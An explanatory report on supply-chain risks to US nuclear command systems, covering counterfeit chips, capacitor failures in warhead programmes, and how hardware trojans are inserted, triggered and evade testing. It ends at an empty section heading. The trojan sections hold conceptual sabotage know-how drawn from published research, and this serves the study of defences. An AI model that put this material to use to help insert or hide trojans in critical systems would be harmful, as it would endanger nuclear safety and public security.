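# Supply-chain compromise of AI components and commercial software in nuclear command systems

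## What goes into a nuclear command system, and who supplies it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, links, computers, procedures and people that warns a government of nuclear attack and carries its orders to nuclear forces. The supply chain for each machine in the system includes everyone who designs, makes, ships, installs, updates or maintains its parts. Supply-chain compromise occurs when someone in that chain, or an intruder acting through it, deliberately subverts a part. The attacker does not need to break into a command post, because the customer installs the compromised part.

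The American system is the best documented, and the government is rebuilding it. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces its growth from the Arctic radar line of the 1950s to its last major upgrade in the 1980s, and describes a patchwork that separate programmes built up over decades. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising it would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the change is from analogue to digital equipment, which the Federation of American Scientists, in *On the Precipice* (2026), says brings gains in speed and resilience along with "unprecedented vulnerabilities". Digital equipment can also involve more suppliers. Besides its hardware, the networked computer that replaces an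 analogue relay has firmware, an operating system, borrowed code and a stream of updates, each of which may come from a different company.

The number of systems in American NC3 is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) puts the number at more than 200, and Mishra put it at about 204 in *Q&A* (2025), an Institute for Security and Technology interview. The counts probably differ because people define "system" differently. A satellite constellation and a single type of radio receiver could each count as one.

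Saltini and her co-authors describe Russia's nuclear command system as vast and decades old, like the American one; China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware; and India's and Pakistan's as more centralised. A state with no old hardware to retrofit can adopt current technology sooner, so a system's age is a poor guide to how much its suppliers could harm it.

### From warning to order

The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System watch for the heat of rocket exhaust and can detect a missile launch within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars, including PAVE PAWS, PARCS and COBRA DANE, then track the missile in flight.

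Software in processing units searches the raw detections for signs of a launch or a ballistic trajectory. According to Saltini and colleagues, the system automatically generates an alert if the data cross a preset threshold, but in American practice only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The two systems must also work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, a requirement the Pentagon calls dual phenomenology. A network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment then collates the evidence and assesses whether North America, American assets or American allies are under attack.

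That judgment goes to the command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there check it against other sources and bring the President, who alone can decide to use nuclear weapons, into conference with advisers. The centres also use software to calculate trajectories, likely points of impact and the time left, and to set out options for people who may have only minutes to choose.

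Once the President has decided, the Omaha operations centre of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, sends Emergency Action Messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Software composes and authenticates these messages, which can travel by telephone line, undersea cable or hardened satellite. About ten fixed transmitters around the world broadcast at very low frequency to submerged submarines, which can receive these broadcasts but cannot reply on that link. If the ground stations are destroyed, E-6B aircraft can relay the order and can also launch land-based missiles from the air.

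Designers of this chain work to a requirement that officials call "always/never": a launch order from the President must always get through, and a weapon must never go off without one. A bad component could defeat either half, for example a receiver that fails under stress or a device that accepts a forged message. A false warning doesn't fit neatly under either half, because every machine after the sensor may work perfectly while the President decides on wrong information.

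Saltini and colleagues quote a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that most of these systems support conventional missions as well as nuclear ones. A part can therefore enter the nuclear chain through a programme whose buyers were thinking mainly of conventional missions.

### Who does the buying

No single office buys all this equipment. The military services procure, operate and maintain their own NC3 systems, and the Defense Information Systems Agency manages shared infrastructure and provides cyber defence. Vice Admiral Richard Correll described this arrangement in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee before he took command of STRATCOM in December 2025. Air Force Global Strike Command is responsible for 68% of the nuclear command and control systems.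 STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center sets requirements and engineering standards for everyone involved, but Correll opposed giving it even limited authority to acquire systems. An under secretary of defense oversees all NC3 acquisition.

The engineers with the widest view of the architecture do not sign the contracts, and each contracting office knows its own programme best. As a result, people may not notice that several programmes share a chip or software library, and therefore a supply-chain risk, unless someone compares the parts lists.

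### The layers of a single node

The computer that processes returns from a warning radar is one node in the chain. It has at least four layers, and up to two more if it uses machine learning or depends on something outside the building. The right-hand column gives the usual pattern in computing generally, which may not hold for a particular military machine.

| Layer | Its job in the radar computer | Usual supplier |
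|---|---|---|
| Chips | Turn the returning signal into numbers and do the arithmetic | A design company, often with a separate factory |
| Firmware | Starts each circuit board and controls its hardware | The maker of the chip or board |
| Operating system and libraries | Share out memory and processor time; provide ready-made routines | Software companies and open-source projects |
| Contractor's application | Turns detections into tracks and alerts | A defence contractor and its subcontractors |
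| Model | Sorts or combines data by means of learned numbers, called weights | The contractor, or an outside developer whose model the contractor adapts |
| Outside service | Carries, stores or supplies data from beyond the node | Telephone, satellite or cloud companies |

Public accounts of NC3 mostly name suppliers for whole programmes. Sierra Nevada Corporation holds the contract for the aircraft that will replace the E-4B, the President's airborne command post. Lockheed Martin is the main contractor for the next infrared warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and Northrop Grumman is designing those for polar orbit. BAE Systems is developing a Navy data link that Saltini and colleagues count among the feeds for nuclear decision support. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Cortino and Murphy's paper names the maker of a chip, the author of any firmware or the operating system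 in any of these systems. Saltini and colleagues quote Raytheon publicity that gives more detail about the components of one radar, the AN/TPY-2. It advertises arrays made with gallium nitride, a semiconductor material, and a named package of computing software. But the AN/TPY-2 is a missile-defence radar, and the quoted passage does not name the maker of the semiconductors.

Commercial content in general is better documented. Two of the aircraft in the chain are modified Boeing airliners, the E-4B (a 747) and the E-6B (a 707). Cortino and Murphy write that the communications network relies on both government and commercial infrastructure, including some ordinary telephone lines. They add that the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications towards "internet-like networks and digital services" whose performance in wartime conditions is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that defence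 officials have sought to use commercial systems in future improvements.

NC3 may gain more suppliers. Defense Daily reported in *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* that STRATCOM is setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance and has invited businesses and universities to join. The invitation is to take part in research, not a contract to supply equipment, and nothing about the alliance shows that a member's product has entered the command chain. All of this evidence establishes that NC3 has commercial content, but not how much or in which layer. An assessment of supply-chain risk in the lower layers would need those facts first.

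### Where AI is in use, and where people expect it

Most of the AI that analysts have identified in American NC3 is an older type. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), missile-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. These programs always give the same output for the same input. They have no learned weights, so an attacker cannot hide a behaviour in them through training, but could still tamper with their code. Saltini and colleagues list further automation: algorithms that characterise threats for the attack-assessment network, systems that report the readiness of nuclear forces without manual polling, and software that lays out options at command centres. None of these functions requires machine learning, and the list does not show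 which of them use it.

Mishra and Reiner name one fielded tool, Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Their source is a 2021 news report. They present Pathfinder as an aid to the warning data that NORAD receives, but do not say that it feeds the formal assessment of a nuclear attack. It is still a useful case because it brings commercial sensor data into a command with a nuclear-warning role. They name no system in their other examples, which include image recognition for tracking mobile launchers and language processing for diplomatic messages.

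In the July 2025 interview, Mishra went further, saying that sensors and early-warning components already use AI to detect and track threats and that integration was under way broadly across NC3. She is a think-tank specialist, not an official, and she named no system in the interview. She and her co-authors say they had to rely on inference because large parts of NC3 remain classified. One of their inferences is weak. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories as a sign that AI is probably entering NC3 already, but those laboratories research and design weapons and do not run the warning and command network. Saltini and colleagues also expect the next version of the BAE data link to include AI, based on STRATCOM's stated priorities. The company's description of the link does not mention AI.

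Officials have spoken mainly about intentions. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told Congress in March 2025 that STRATCOM will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. In the same statement, as Mishra and Reiner reproduce it, he described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. This wording suggests that STRATCOM did not yet have machine learning there, at least not on the scale he wanted. Congress wrote into the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities.

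Proposals go further than either. The Federation of American Scientists argued in January 2026 that NC3 modernisation can succeed only if it includes AI. Another of its publications, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, expects AI to enter early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first, and warns of exploitable software and of operators who trust a machine too readily. These arguments concern what should or probably will happen, and are not evidence that a modern trained model, let alone a large language model, is already part of the chain from warning to order.

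### Four ways for a component to be bad

Suppose the radar computer fails or behaves oddly, and engineers trace the trouble to one part. The part may be a fraud, such as a used chip re-marked as new and sold by a dealer who wants money and would prefer that the chip worked. It may have a defect, which is an honest mistake in design or manufacture. It may have an exploitable flaw, which is an honest mistake that an outsider can use, such as an error in a software library that lets a specially built message take control of the machine. Or someone may have sabotaged the part by changing it on purpose to harm or spy on the user.

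These problems call for different evidence. Age and stress expose fraudulent parts and many defects, so years of good service are some evidence against both. Good service is much weaker evidence against a flaw that no adversary has yet found, or against a hidden function that waits for a signal. The categories can also be hard to tell apart. A saboteur can sell through the same dealers as a fraudster and disguise a deliberate weakness as a programmer's mistake. An engineer can often establish what a part does by examining it, but explaining why it does so takes some evidence of intent. Without that, the most an investigation can conclude may be "flaw, origin unknown".

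US law defines supply-chain risk by an adversary's intent. Section 2786 of title 50 of the US Code, which GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) quotes, describes it as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system or an item supplied for it. The subversion may affect the item's design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance. Its aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works or is used.

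The definition's first element excludes dishonest dealers and careless engineers, however much damage they do. An exploitable flaw seems to be covered only because an adversary might use it. The wording is otherwise broad enough to cover a chip that leaks secrets but never fails, and a poisoned update ten years after purchase, since maintenance is on the list.

The definition comes from a law that lets the Secretary of Energy exclude risky suppliers. It applies mainly to nuclear weapons, their components, and the items used to design, produce and maintain them, along with certain information technology. The definition also describes the danger to a warning radar well, but the Secretary's power does not extend to a radar that the Space Force orders, because the Department of Defense buys NC3.

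### What counts as evidence about NC3

That gap between warheads and command systems recurs throughout the subject. There are three kinds of evidence about supply-chain compromise in the nuclear field, and a case of one kind proves nothing about the others without an argument connecting them.

A bad component in a warning sensor, a command post, or a link or terminal that carries nuclear orders would be direct evidence about NC3. Evidence from warheads and missile defence applies to NC3 only in some cases. GAO reported in 2019, citing Energy Department documents, that a counterfeit or sabotaged component could make a nuclear weapon malfunction, and noted a trend towards foreign supply chains for some nonnuclear parts. Warheads and NC3 have different buyers and factories, so this finding is relevant only where the two share a part, a supplier or a weakness in purchasing. Missile defence can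 provide more direct evidence because some warning and tracking radars serve both missions, so a bad part in one of them is also a bad part in NC3. A bad part in an interceptor missile shows only that military purchasing failed to catch it.

Suppliers' business networks are the third source, and the furthest removed. An intruder who reads a contractor's email would still have to get from the office network to the place where engineers build the radar, alter it there, get the change past acceptance tests and have it survive installation. Such intrusions are worth recording because stolen designs might help with each step, but stealing documents does not by itself compromise a component.

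The Congressional Research Service and Cortino and Murphy both review the threats to NC3, and neither reports a confirmed case of supply-chain compromise. This is only mildly reassuring, because much of the system is secret, a government that found a sabotaged part would have good reason to keep quiet, and successful sabotage may go undetected. Federal law requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack, and Congress used its defence act for 2022 to order an independent review of nuclear weapons and NC3. The Congressional Research Service describes both mandates but gives no findings.

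Officials treat suppliers as a concern, but it is hard to tell exactly what they mean. In written answers a few months before a March 2026 hearing, Correll cited "supply chain challenges", along with inflation, as a reason the nuclear budget had to grow. At the hearing itself, he used the same phrase for one of five evolving threat vectors, alongside cyber and counterspace weapons, which sounds more like a warning about adversaries (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026).

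## Counterfeit parts and commercial parts that do not last

Most counterfeit chips found in American military equipment are genuine chips that someone took off scrapped circuit boards and sold as new, or as a better grade than they are. The Pentagon and its contractors count these as counterfeits along with outright copies. The fullest public description of the trade is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012).

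Scrap electronics from the United States and elsewhere arrive in cities such as Shantou, in southern China. Workers burn the chips off the boards, then wash, dry and sort them. They sand the top of each chip to remove the part number, date code and grade marks, and may cover the scratches with a new coating, a step called blacktopping. Then they print new markings, which can give a later date, a faster speed or a wider temperature range than the originals. Dealers sell the results in the markets of Shenzhen or over the internet. Thomas Sharpe, vice president of a company that tests and sells electronic parts, toured both cities in July 2008. His interpreter told him that local buyers knowingly bought counterfeits to save 70% and accepted that up to 15% might not work.

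The other 85% are the harder problem. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly (2011), then director of the Missile Defense Agency, described to the committee several problems a salvaged chip can have even if it still works. The heat used to remove it from the old board can loosen the circuit inside its package. Rough removal can crack a sealed military part, letting in moisture that corrodes it long after the factory has tested it. A chip may also be a commercial version with military markings, or an early revision that behaves slightly differently from the one the designer specified.

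Buyers often cannot see this history, because the parts pass through so many companies. The committee followed one batch of transistors from Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen to a British distributor, a Californian distributor, and then a broadcasting company in Massachusetts. That company sent them as scrap, in 72 pounds of surplus stock, to a recycler that also sold components. The recycler thought the packaging looked original and sold them as new to a Texas subcontractor, which built them into filters for Raytheon. The filters ended up in the night-vision and targeting units of Navy helicopters, and Raytheon learned of the problem only from the committee.

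Old systems are especially exposed to this trade. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, observed that a manufacturer may make a chip for 18 months while the weapon that uses it serves for 18 years or longer. Military orders are usually too small to keep a production line open, so a repair shop that needs a discontinued chip may have to buy from a broker. But Supply Chain Connect's more recent *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025) notes that parts still in production are not significantly less likely to be suspect than discontinued ones. Both observations can be true if the danger depends more on the seller than on the part. Counterfeiters copy whatever people want to buy, but the buyer of a current chip can order it from the maker, and the buyer of a discontinued one often cannot. On that reading, NC3 equipment from the 1980s is the most exposed, and new equipment would become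 exposed when its own chips went out of production.

### The Senate inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry in March 2011 and published its report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), in May 2012. Its staff asked some large defence contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. According to the conclusions that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) released with the report, they reported about 1,800 cases involving more than a million parts from more than 650 suppliers. Staff then used the paperwork to trace well over 100 of these cases back from buyer to seller. They traced more than 70% of the suspect parts to China. Britain and Canada were the next most common sources, and in both countries the committee found dealers reselling Chinese parts.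 China refused the investigators entry, so the account of the workshops comes from witnesses such as Sharpe.

These figures cover only the cases that part of the industry had noticed and was willing to disclose. They cannot be converted into a rate because the committee did not report how many parts the same companies had bought. The committee also did not say that it had picked the traced cases at random, so the 70% is only a rough guide to the other 1,700. The total probably understates the problem, since a counterfeit that passed every test would not have been reported. However, these were suspected counterfeits, and some may have been genuine parts.

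The committee examined three cases in depth, the Navy helicopter and two aircraft, and in each the Pentagon did not know about the parts until the inquiry began. One case involved a memory chip in cockpit displays made by L-3 Communications. The company noticed in November 2010 that the chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 27%. By then it had installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays, according to the hearing record, or more than 400, according to the final report as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

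### The THAAD mission computers

The system closest to nuclear command among those the committee named was Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which shoots down ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. In September 2010 Honeywell found signs that memory chips it had bought from an independent distributor were used and refurbished. By then it had built them into mission computers and sold the computers to Lockheed Martin, which supplied them to the Missile Defense Agency. *DOD Pledges Action Against Suspect Electronics* (2012), a news article that quotes the committee's findings, reports that 50 computers were delivered with suspect chips and that one of them had flown in a test launch. The agency told the committee that if the chips had failed, the missile would probably have failed too.

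Estimates of the repair cost range from $2.6 million, the amount spent by October 2011, to O'Reilly's round figure of $3 million. Levin cited "nearly $2.7 million" and complained that taxpayers had paid it. O'Reilly also described a case in which one failed acceptance test led investigators to more than 1,700 suspect memory parts. The agency had to replace almost 800 that were already in assembled hardware. He did not name the system, but it may have been THAAD, since the type of part fits. He listed seven incidents since 2006, all involving distributors that the original manufacturer had not authorised. He testified that his agency had no indication of counterfeits in any critical hardware then in the field.

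The THAAD chips were interceptor parts, so they are relevant only to military purchasing. They got past two large, experienced contractors and into a weapon where one chip mattered, but they are not evidence of an attack. After the hearing, the military news service DVIDS quoted a Pentagon spokesman who called the counterfeits "typically used, discarded parts that are then refurbished". The department's press secretary added that they had caused no deaths and no catastrophic mission failure. O'Reilly raised the possibility that an enemy could hide a function in such a part, but he gave no example.

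### Reporting since 2012

The inquiry also found that the companies had told the government little about these parts. Contractors and agencies can warn each other about bad parts through a shared database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). It received 271 reports in 2009 and 2010, compared with the 1,800 cases the committee found. The Pentagon made reporting mandatory for its own agencies in 2013 and for many contractors in 2014.

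GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from the first two years. Officials said reports peaked early because attention from Congress had prompted contractors to search their stockrooms, and because for a short time in 2011 companies could report a part without naming its supplier. They attributed part of the later decline to contractors choosing independent distributors more carefully.

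That may be true, but GAO also found signs that agencies were not reporting what they knew. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90% of the military's repair parts, submitted nine reports in five years, only one of them in the last two. The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency submitted none and left reporting to their contractors. In a separate Navy-run system for recording faulty parts, GAO found 268 entries that staff had labelled suspected counterfeits, of which only 10 had clearly reached GIDEP. Some of the other suspicions will have proved groundless, but defence officials told GAO that at least some of those parts should have been reported to GIDEP. The agencies also disagreed about how much proof a report required.

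Public figures for later years come mainly from ERAI, a private company that collects reports from across the electronics trade and lets members submit them anonymously. GAO noted that ERAI received over 4,000 reports of suspected counterfeits from 2011 to 2015, more than seven times the GIDEP total, but GAO did not check the reports' reliability. ERAI recorded 768 suspect or otherwise nonconforming parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. ERAI's *2024 Annual Report* gives 1,055, the most since 2015. That is a 34% rise from 2023 (the report states 25%), but the rise is only 3% without the 248 parts that came from the US government in one batch. The total fell in 2025. ERAI's *2025 Annual Report* again ranks Xilinx as the most counterfeited brand. Counterfeit Xilinx chips had also turned up in one of the aircraft that the Senate committee studied.

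ERAI counted roughly 800 reports a year in both the early 2010s and the early 2020s, which suggests a steady trade. It is unclear from these figures how many of the parts were bound for military equipment, let alone for NC3.

### What each test detects

In 2011 GAO set up a fictitious company, joined two internet trading platforms and bought military-grade parts from the cheapest vendors that gave enough information to complete a purchase. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that it made 16 purchases, all from vendors in China, and that none was legitimate. Four vendors sold it parts under numbers that did not correspond to any real product. A laboratory examined the other 12 purchases, each of which contained several samples. The last column of the table gives the totals of the laboratory's results, which differ because some tests do not suit every type of part.

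| Test | What it can reveal | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched colours, poor or inconsistent markings, bent leads (the metal legs) | 12 of 12 |
| Ordinary solvents | New ink or coating that comes off | 4 of 6 |
| A stronger solvent | Coatings that resist the ordinary ones, sometimes with an old part number underneath | 3 of 4 |
| Scanning electron microscope | Fine traces of sanding or grinding | 10 of 12 |
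| X-ray fluorescence | The wrong metals in the leads | 6 of 12 |
| X-ray imaging | Different internal wiring, or a die (the piece of semiconductor that holds the circuit) of the wrong size | 3 of 12 |
| Opening the package (decapsulation) | The maker's name, part number and revision on the die | 9 of 12 |
| Measuring the package | Dimensions outside the standard | 1 of 12 |
| Soldering | Leads that do not take solder properly | 1 of 12 |

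Visual inspection, the simplest of these tests, flagged every purchase. This may overstate how well inspection works, because GAO chose among the lowest prices and may have bought unusually crude counterfeits. GAO warned that its sample could not support conclusions about the wider market. The laboratory was Sharpe's company, SMT Corp., whose business depends on the counterfeiting problem. Sharpe told the Senate that counterfeiters watch the inspectors and adapt. In 2009 his staff documented a coating that acetone would not remove, and by 2011 they had documented a way of erasing markings that needed no new coating.

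Opening the package gives the most direct evidence about the circuit, but it ruins the chip, so a buyer can open only a sample. It can also miss counterfeits. Three of the 12 purchases passed this inspection because nothing on the die was grounds for rejection, but other tests showed that the outside had been re-marked.

The laboratory did not run electrical tests for GAO. Such tests can catch a dead chip, a damaged one or the wrong circuit. O'Reilly described a voltage regulator that behaved wrongly during acceptance testing and turned out to have the wrong markings and varying dies. But he warned that a used chip with the correct die can pass acceptance tests and go into service. Laboratory findings can also be ambiguous. The trade publication I-Connect007 describes parts with visible anomalies that analysts could not at first reject, because an approved step in preparing the leads could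 have caused the same marks.

GAO's purchases of one memory chip bear more directly on nuclear command than anything in the Senate inquiry. Four of the 12 purchases were of this chip, sold under a part number that the military has used in at least 41 weapon systems, including the ballistic missile early warning system and the Trident submarine. All four were suspect, and in one of them the two chips that the laboratory opened contained a competitor's circuit. GAO did not find a counterfeit in either system, but it showed that in 2011 anyone searching the internet for this part could easily have bought a fake.

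### How many parts to test

Since the more revealing tests are slow or destructive, buyers usually test a sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large delivery is counterfeit and an inspector picks *n* parts at random. Each pick is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them are genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one counterfeit is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

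If 1% of the parts are counterfeit, an inspector who tests 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one counterfeit, and would have to test 299 to raise that chance to 95%. If the test detects only half of the counterfeits, the effective counterfeit rate is 0.5%. The inspector then has a 39% chance of finding one in 100 parts and would have to test 598 to reach 95%.

The second calculation assumes that the test misses each counterfeit independently of the others. But counterfeits in a single delivery often come from one workshop that used one method. If there is an even chance that the test can detect that method at all, testing 100 parts gives a 32% chance of finding a counterfeit, and testing more parts cannot raise that chance above 50%. Adding a second type of test would help more than testing more parts.

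The formula also fails if the seller influences which parts the inspector sees. In the L-3 case, the Chinese supplier chose 18 memory chips and sent them to the American distributor for testing, which found them authentic. The supplier then sold more than 10,000 others, which L-3 could accept without another test under its rules at the time. If a tenth of that delivery was counterfeit, 18 chips picked at random would have had an 85% chance of including one, but that figure doesn't apply to chips the supplier picked. Some counterfeiters splice authentic parts into the beginning, middle and end of a reel because they know that companies often test those places. Sometimes a firm working for the buyer tests fewer parts than it was hired to test. BAE Systems hired a firm to obtain and screen about 300 chips for a Navy aircraft, but the firm screened only the first 50 and sent on the rest uninspected.

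Sampling works better against fraud than against sabotage, because a dealer has to sell many bad parts to make money, while a saboteur may need only one. If a delivery of 10,000 chips contained a single altered one, a random sample of 100 would have a 1% chance of including it.

### The warhead capacitors

A part can pass all these tests and match its label but still be unsuitable for the job. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that produces warheads, had this problem in two programmes at once. The B61-12 is a rebuilt gravity bomb, and the W88 Alt 370 is an alteration to a submarine-launched warhead that includes new arming, fuzing and firing equipment. Both designs used commercial capacitors, which store electric charge and cost about $5 each.

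Charles Verdon, then the NNSA's deputy administrator for defence programmes, described the capacitor failures in a written statement to a House subcommittee, *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs* (Verdon, 2019). The capacitors had worked in every system test, whether tested singly, in major assemblies or in complete weapons in flight. But a warhead has to work for 20 to 30 years after production, so engineers applied higher voltages than the design called for, along with heat and mechanical shock, to learn how the parts might age. Some failed, although tests about three years earlier had shown the same components meeting the requirements.

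Verdon gave the main reason at the hearing itself, whose transcript the House Armed Services Committee published under the same title (2020). The NNSA had underestimated how much commercial parts can vary between production lots, even from a single vendor. Good results from one lot are weak evidence about the next, so a buyer has to repeat the sampling calculation for each delivery. The mistake mattered more than it would have during the Cold War, because the share of these components provided by outside suppliers had risen from about 30% then to about 70% by 2019.

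An expert panel advised in June 2019 that replacing the capacitors was more prudent than risking a failure, although failure under exaggerated stress does not prove that a part would have failed in service. The NNSA agreed. The replacements cost about $75 each because their maker builds them to a stricter standard, which did not exist when the NNSA bought the originals. The change delayed both programmes by 18 to 20 months. Verdon estimated the extra cost at $720–850 million, including $600–700 million for the B61-12 and $120–150 million for the W88. He hoped to cover it with money from other warhead programmes.

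The higher price of the new capacitors accounts for little of the cost of up to $850 million. *New Nuke Capacitors Will Cost Up to $850M* (Leone, 2019) cites independent estimates of about 480 bombs and 350 warheads. Even with a thousand capacitors in each weapon, the extra $70 per part would add less than $60 million. Most of the cost must therefore come from delay and rework, and the schedules had little room for either. The Navy's witness told the subcommittee that earlier difficulties had used up all the slack in the W88 programme. *U.S. Bomb Programs Face Delays, Cost Hikes* (Reif, 2019) notes that the NNSA's own independent cost office had predicted a two-year delay to the B61-12 in 2016, before anyone knew about the capacitor problem.

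The case is good evidence that a genuine commercial part can pass every functional test and still not suit equipment that must last for decades without repair. It applies most closely to warning satellites, which nobody can open after launch. Commercial parts may still suit other NC3 equipment. Technicians can replace a capacitor in a command-post computer, for example, and the computer itself may be obsolete in ten years.

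None of the witnesses suggested sabotage, and the facts they gave can be explained without it. Manufactured parts normally vary between lots, and Verdon blamed his own agency's process for introducing commercial parts. A hostile supplier could in principle exploit the same weakness by delivering a lot that works when new but wears out early. Stress tests might expose such a lot because they speed up ageing, but they probably would not expose a hidden function that activates only when it receives a signal.

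## Malicious circuits hidden in chips

A hardware trojan is a hidden function deliberately built into a circuit. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides such an attack into a trigger and a payload. The trigger responds to a rare condition inside the chip, and the payload is what the circuit then does. For example, a trojan in a chip that encrypts radio messages could wait for a particular number in the incoming data, then bypass the encryption so that the radio sends the messages unencrypted. Until that number arrived, the chip would work as specified.

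Counterfeiters work on finished chips, but a saboteur who wants to add a function to a chip usually needs access to its design or the factory that makes it. Many people have access to one or the other in their ordinary work.

### Who could alter a chip, and when

Engineers describe a new chip in a language much like a programming language, and they usually buy parts of the description as ready-made blocks, such as a memory controller or a test port. The company that sells a block can hide a function in it, and so can a dishonest employee of the chip designer or an intruder in the designer's network. Software tools then turn the description into logic gates, each performing one small logical operation, and arrange them on the chip. Anyone who controls those tools can alter the circuit without touching the description that the engineers read.

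The finished layout goes to a factory as a file of shapes. Few design companies own a modern factory because building one is so expensive. Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. The factory uses the file to make masks, which are stencils for the layers of the chip. It then uses the masks to print each layer on a silicon wafer and to treat selected areas chemically. An attacker could edit the file before the factory makes the masks, substitute a mask, or alter the chemical treatment. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person with access to the files could edit them alone. But an attacker in the factory has less information and freedom than one in the design office. The file shows only shapes, so the attacker must first work out what each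 part of the circuit does. In practice, the attacker also cannot enlarge the chip or move its parts.

Chips can also be compromised at later stages. A test laboratory could leave out the test that would expose a malicious circuit, though it could hardly add one itself. The company that seals chips into packages could seal in a different chip, and the company that solders them to circuit boards could add a component between two genuine chips. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) also lists replacing a genuine chip with an altered copy during assembly or shipping. Such a copy could reach buyers through the same dealers as re-marked parts.

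The stage at which a malicious circuit is inserted also affects how many chips contain it. A change to the design or a mask affects every chip the factory makes from it, whereas swapping chips during shipping may affect only one.

### The published taxonomy

Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, from a website on which researchers share hardware-security material, classifies trojans by six attributes.

| Attribute | What it describes | Categories |
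|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | When the change enters the chip | Specification; design; fabrication; testing; assembly and packaging |
| Abstraction level | How detailed a view of the chip the attacker works with | Whole system; design tools; data flow; gates; layout; physical dimensions |
| Activation | What sets the trojan off | Nothing (always on); an internal trigger, such as a date or a temperature; an external trigger, such as a user's input or another component's output |
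| Effect | What the payload does | Changes a function; degrades performance; leaks information; denies service |
| Location | Which part of the chip or board it affects | Processor; memory; input and output; power supply; clock |
| Physical characteristics | What it looks like in the silicon | Size; how widely its parts are spread; whether it adds or removes components or only alters existing ones; whether it changes the layout |

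How a trojan is activated matters a good deal when an adversary cannot easily reach the equipment. An external trigger works only if the attacker's signal can reach the chip, so isolating a machine gives some protection. An internal clock needs no signal, but the attacker has to choose the date while the chip is being designed or made, perhaps years before a crisis whose timing nobody can predict. A trojan that is always on avoids both problems but has to remain undetected through every test while it is running.

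The effects also differ in how easy they are to recognise as sabotage. A leak leaves the equipment working normally. Degraded reliability can look like ordinary wear, as it would with a capacitor deliberately made to fail early. But Becker and colleagues note in the extended 2014 version of their work that an attacker who makes a chip age faster can hardly predict when it will fail.

### Why functional testing fails

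Factories test chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. Engineers choose inputs that expose natural faults, such as a broken wire, in the circuits they designed. A trojan added in the factory is not in the design, so the tests don't target it and may exercise every legitimate gate on the chip without triggering it.

Random testing does little better. Suppose that the trigger is one 64-bit value. There are 2^64 such values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and the chance that *N* random tests include the right one is roughly

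*N* / 2^64

A trillion tests would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of hitting a particular 64-bit trigger value. At a billion tests a second, those tests would take 17 minutes, but trying every possible value would take about 585 years. At the same speed, a tester could try every value of a 32-bit trigger in about four seconds. If the trigger were two particular 64-bit values in succession, the tester would face 2^128 combinations. Even a lucky hit might go unnoticed, because the tester would notice the payload only if it changed one of the outputs under test.

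Yang and colleagues added a trojan to an open-source processor and had a factory make the chips. When triggered, the trojan gave an ordinary program the powers of the operating system. A program written to trigger it did so easily, but a varied set of standard benchmark programs did not set it off. The analogue trigger relied on gradual changes in voltage, which the digital design tools used to check processors do not model. It could be as small as a single gate, whereas a comparable digital trigger needs hundreds.

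An analogue trigger this small may be unreliable, because chips vary slightly from one to the next, as do the temperature and voltage at which they run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this variation can make the trigger impossible to set off in some chips and far too easy to set off in others. A saboteur who needed a particular machine to fail on a particular day would have to accept that uncertainty or choose a trigger that is easier to set off, which ordinary use or testing would be more likely to activate by accident.

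### Measuring power, heat and timing

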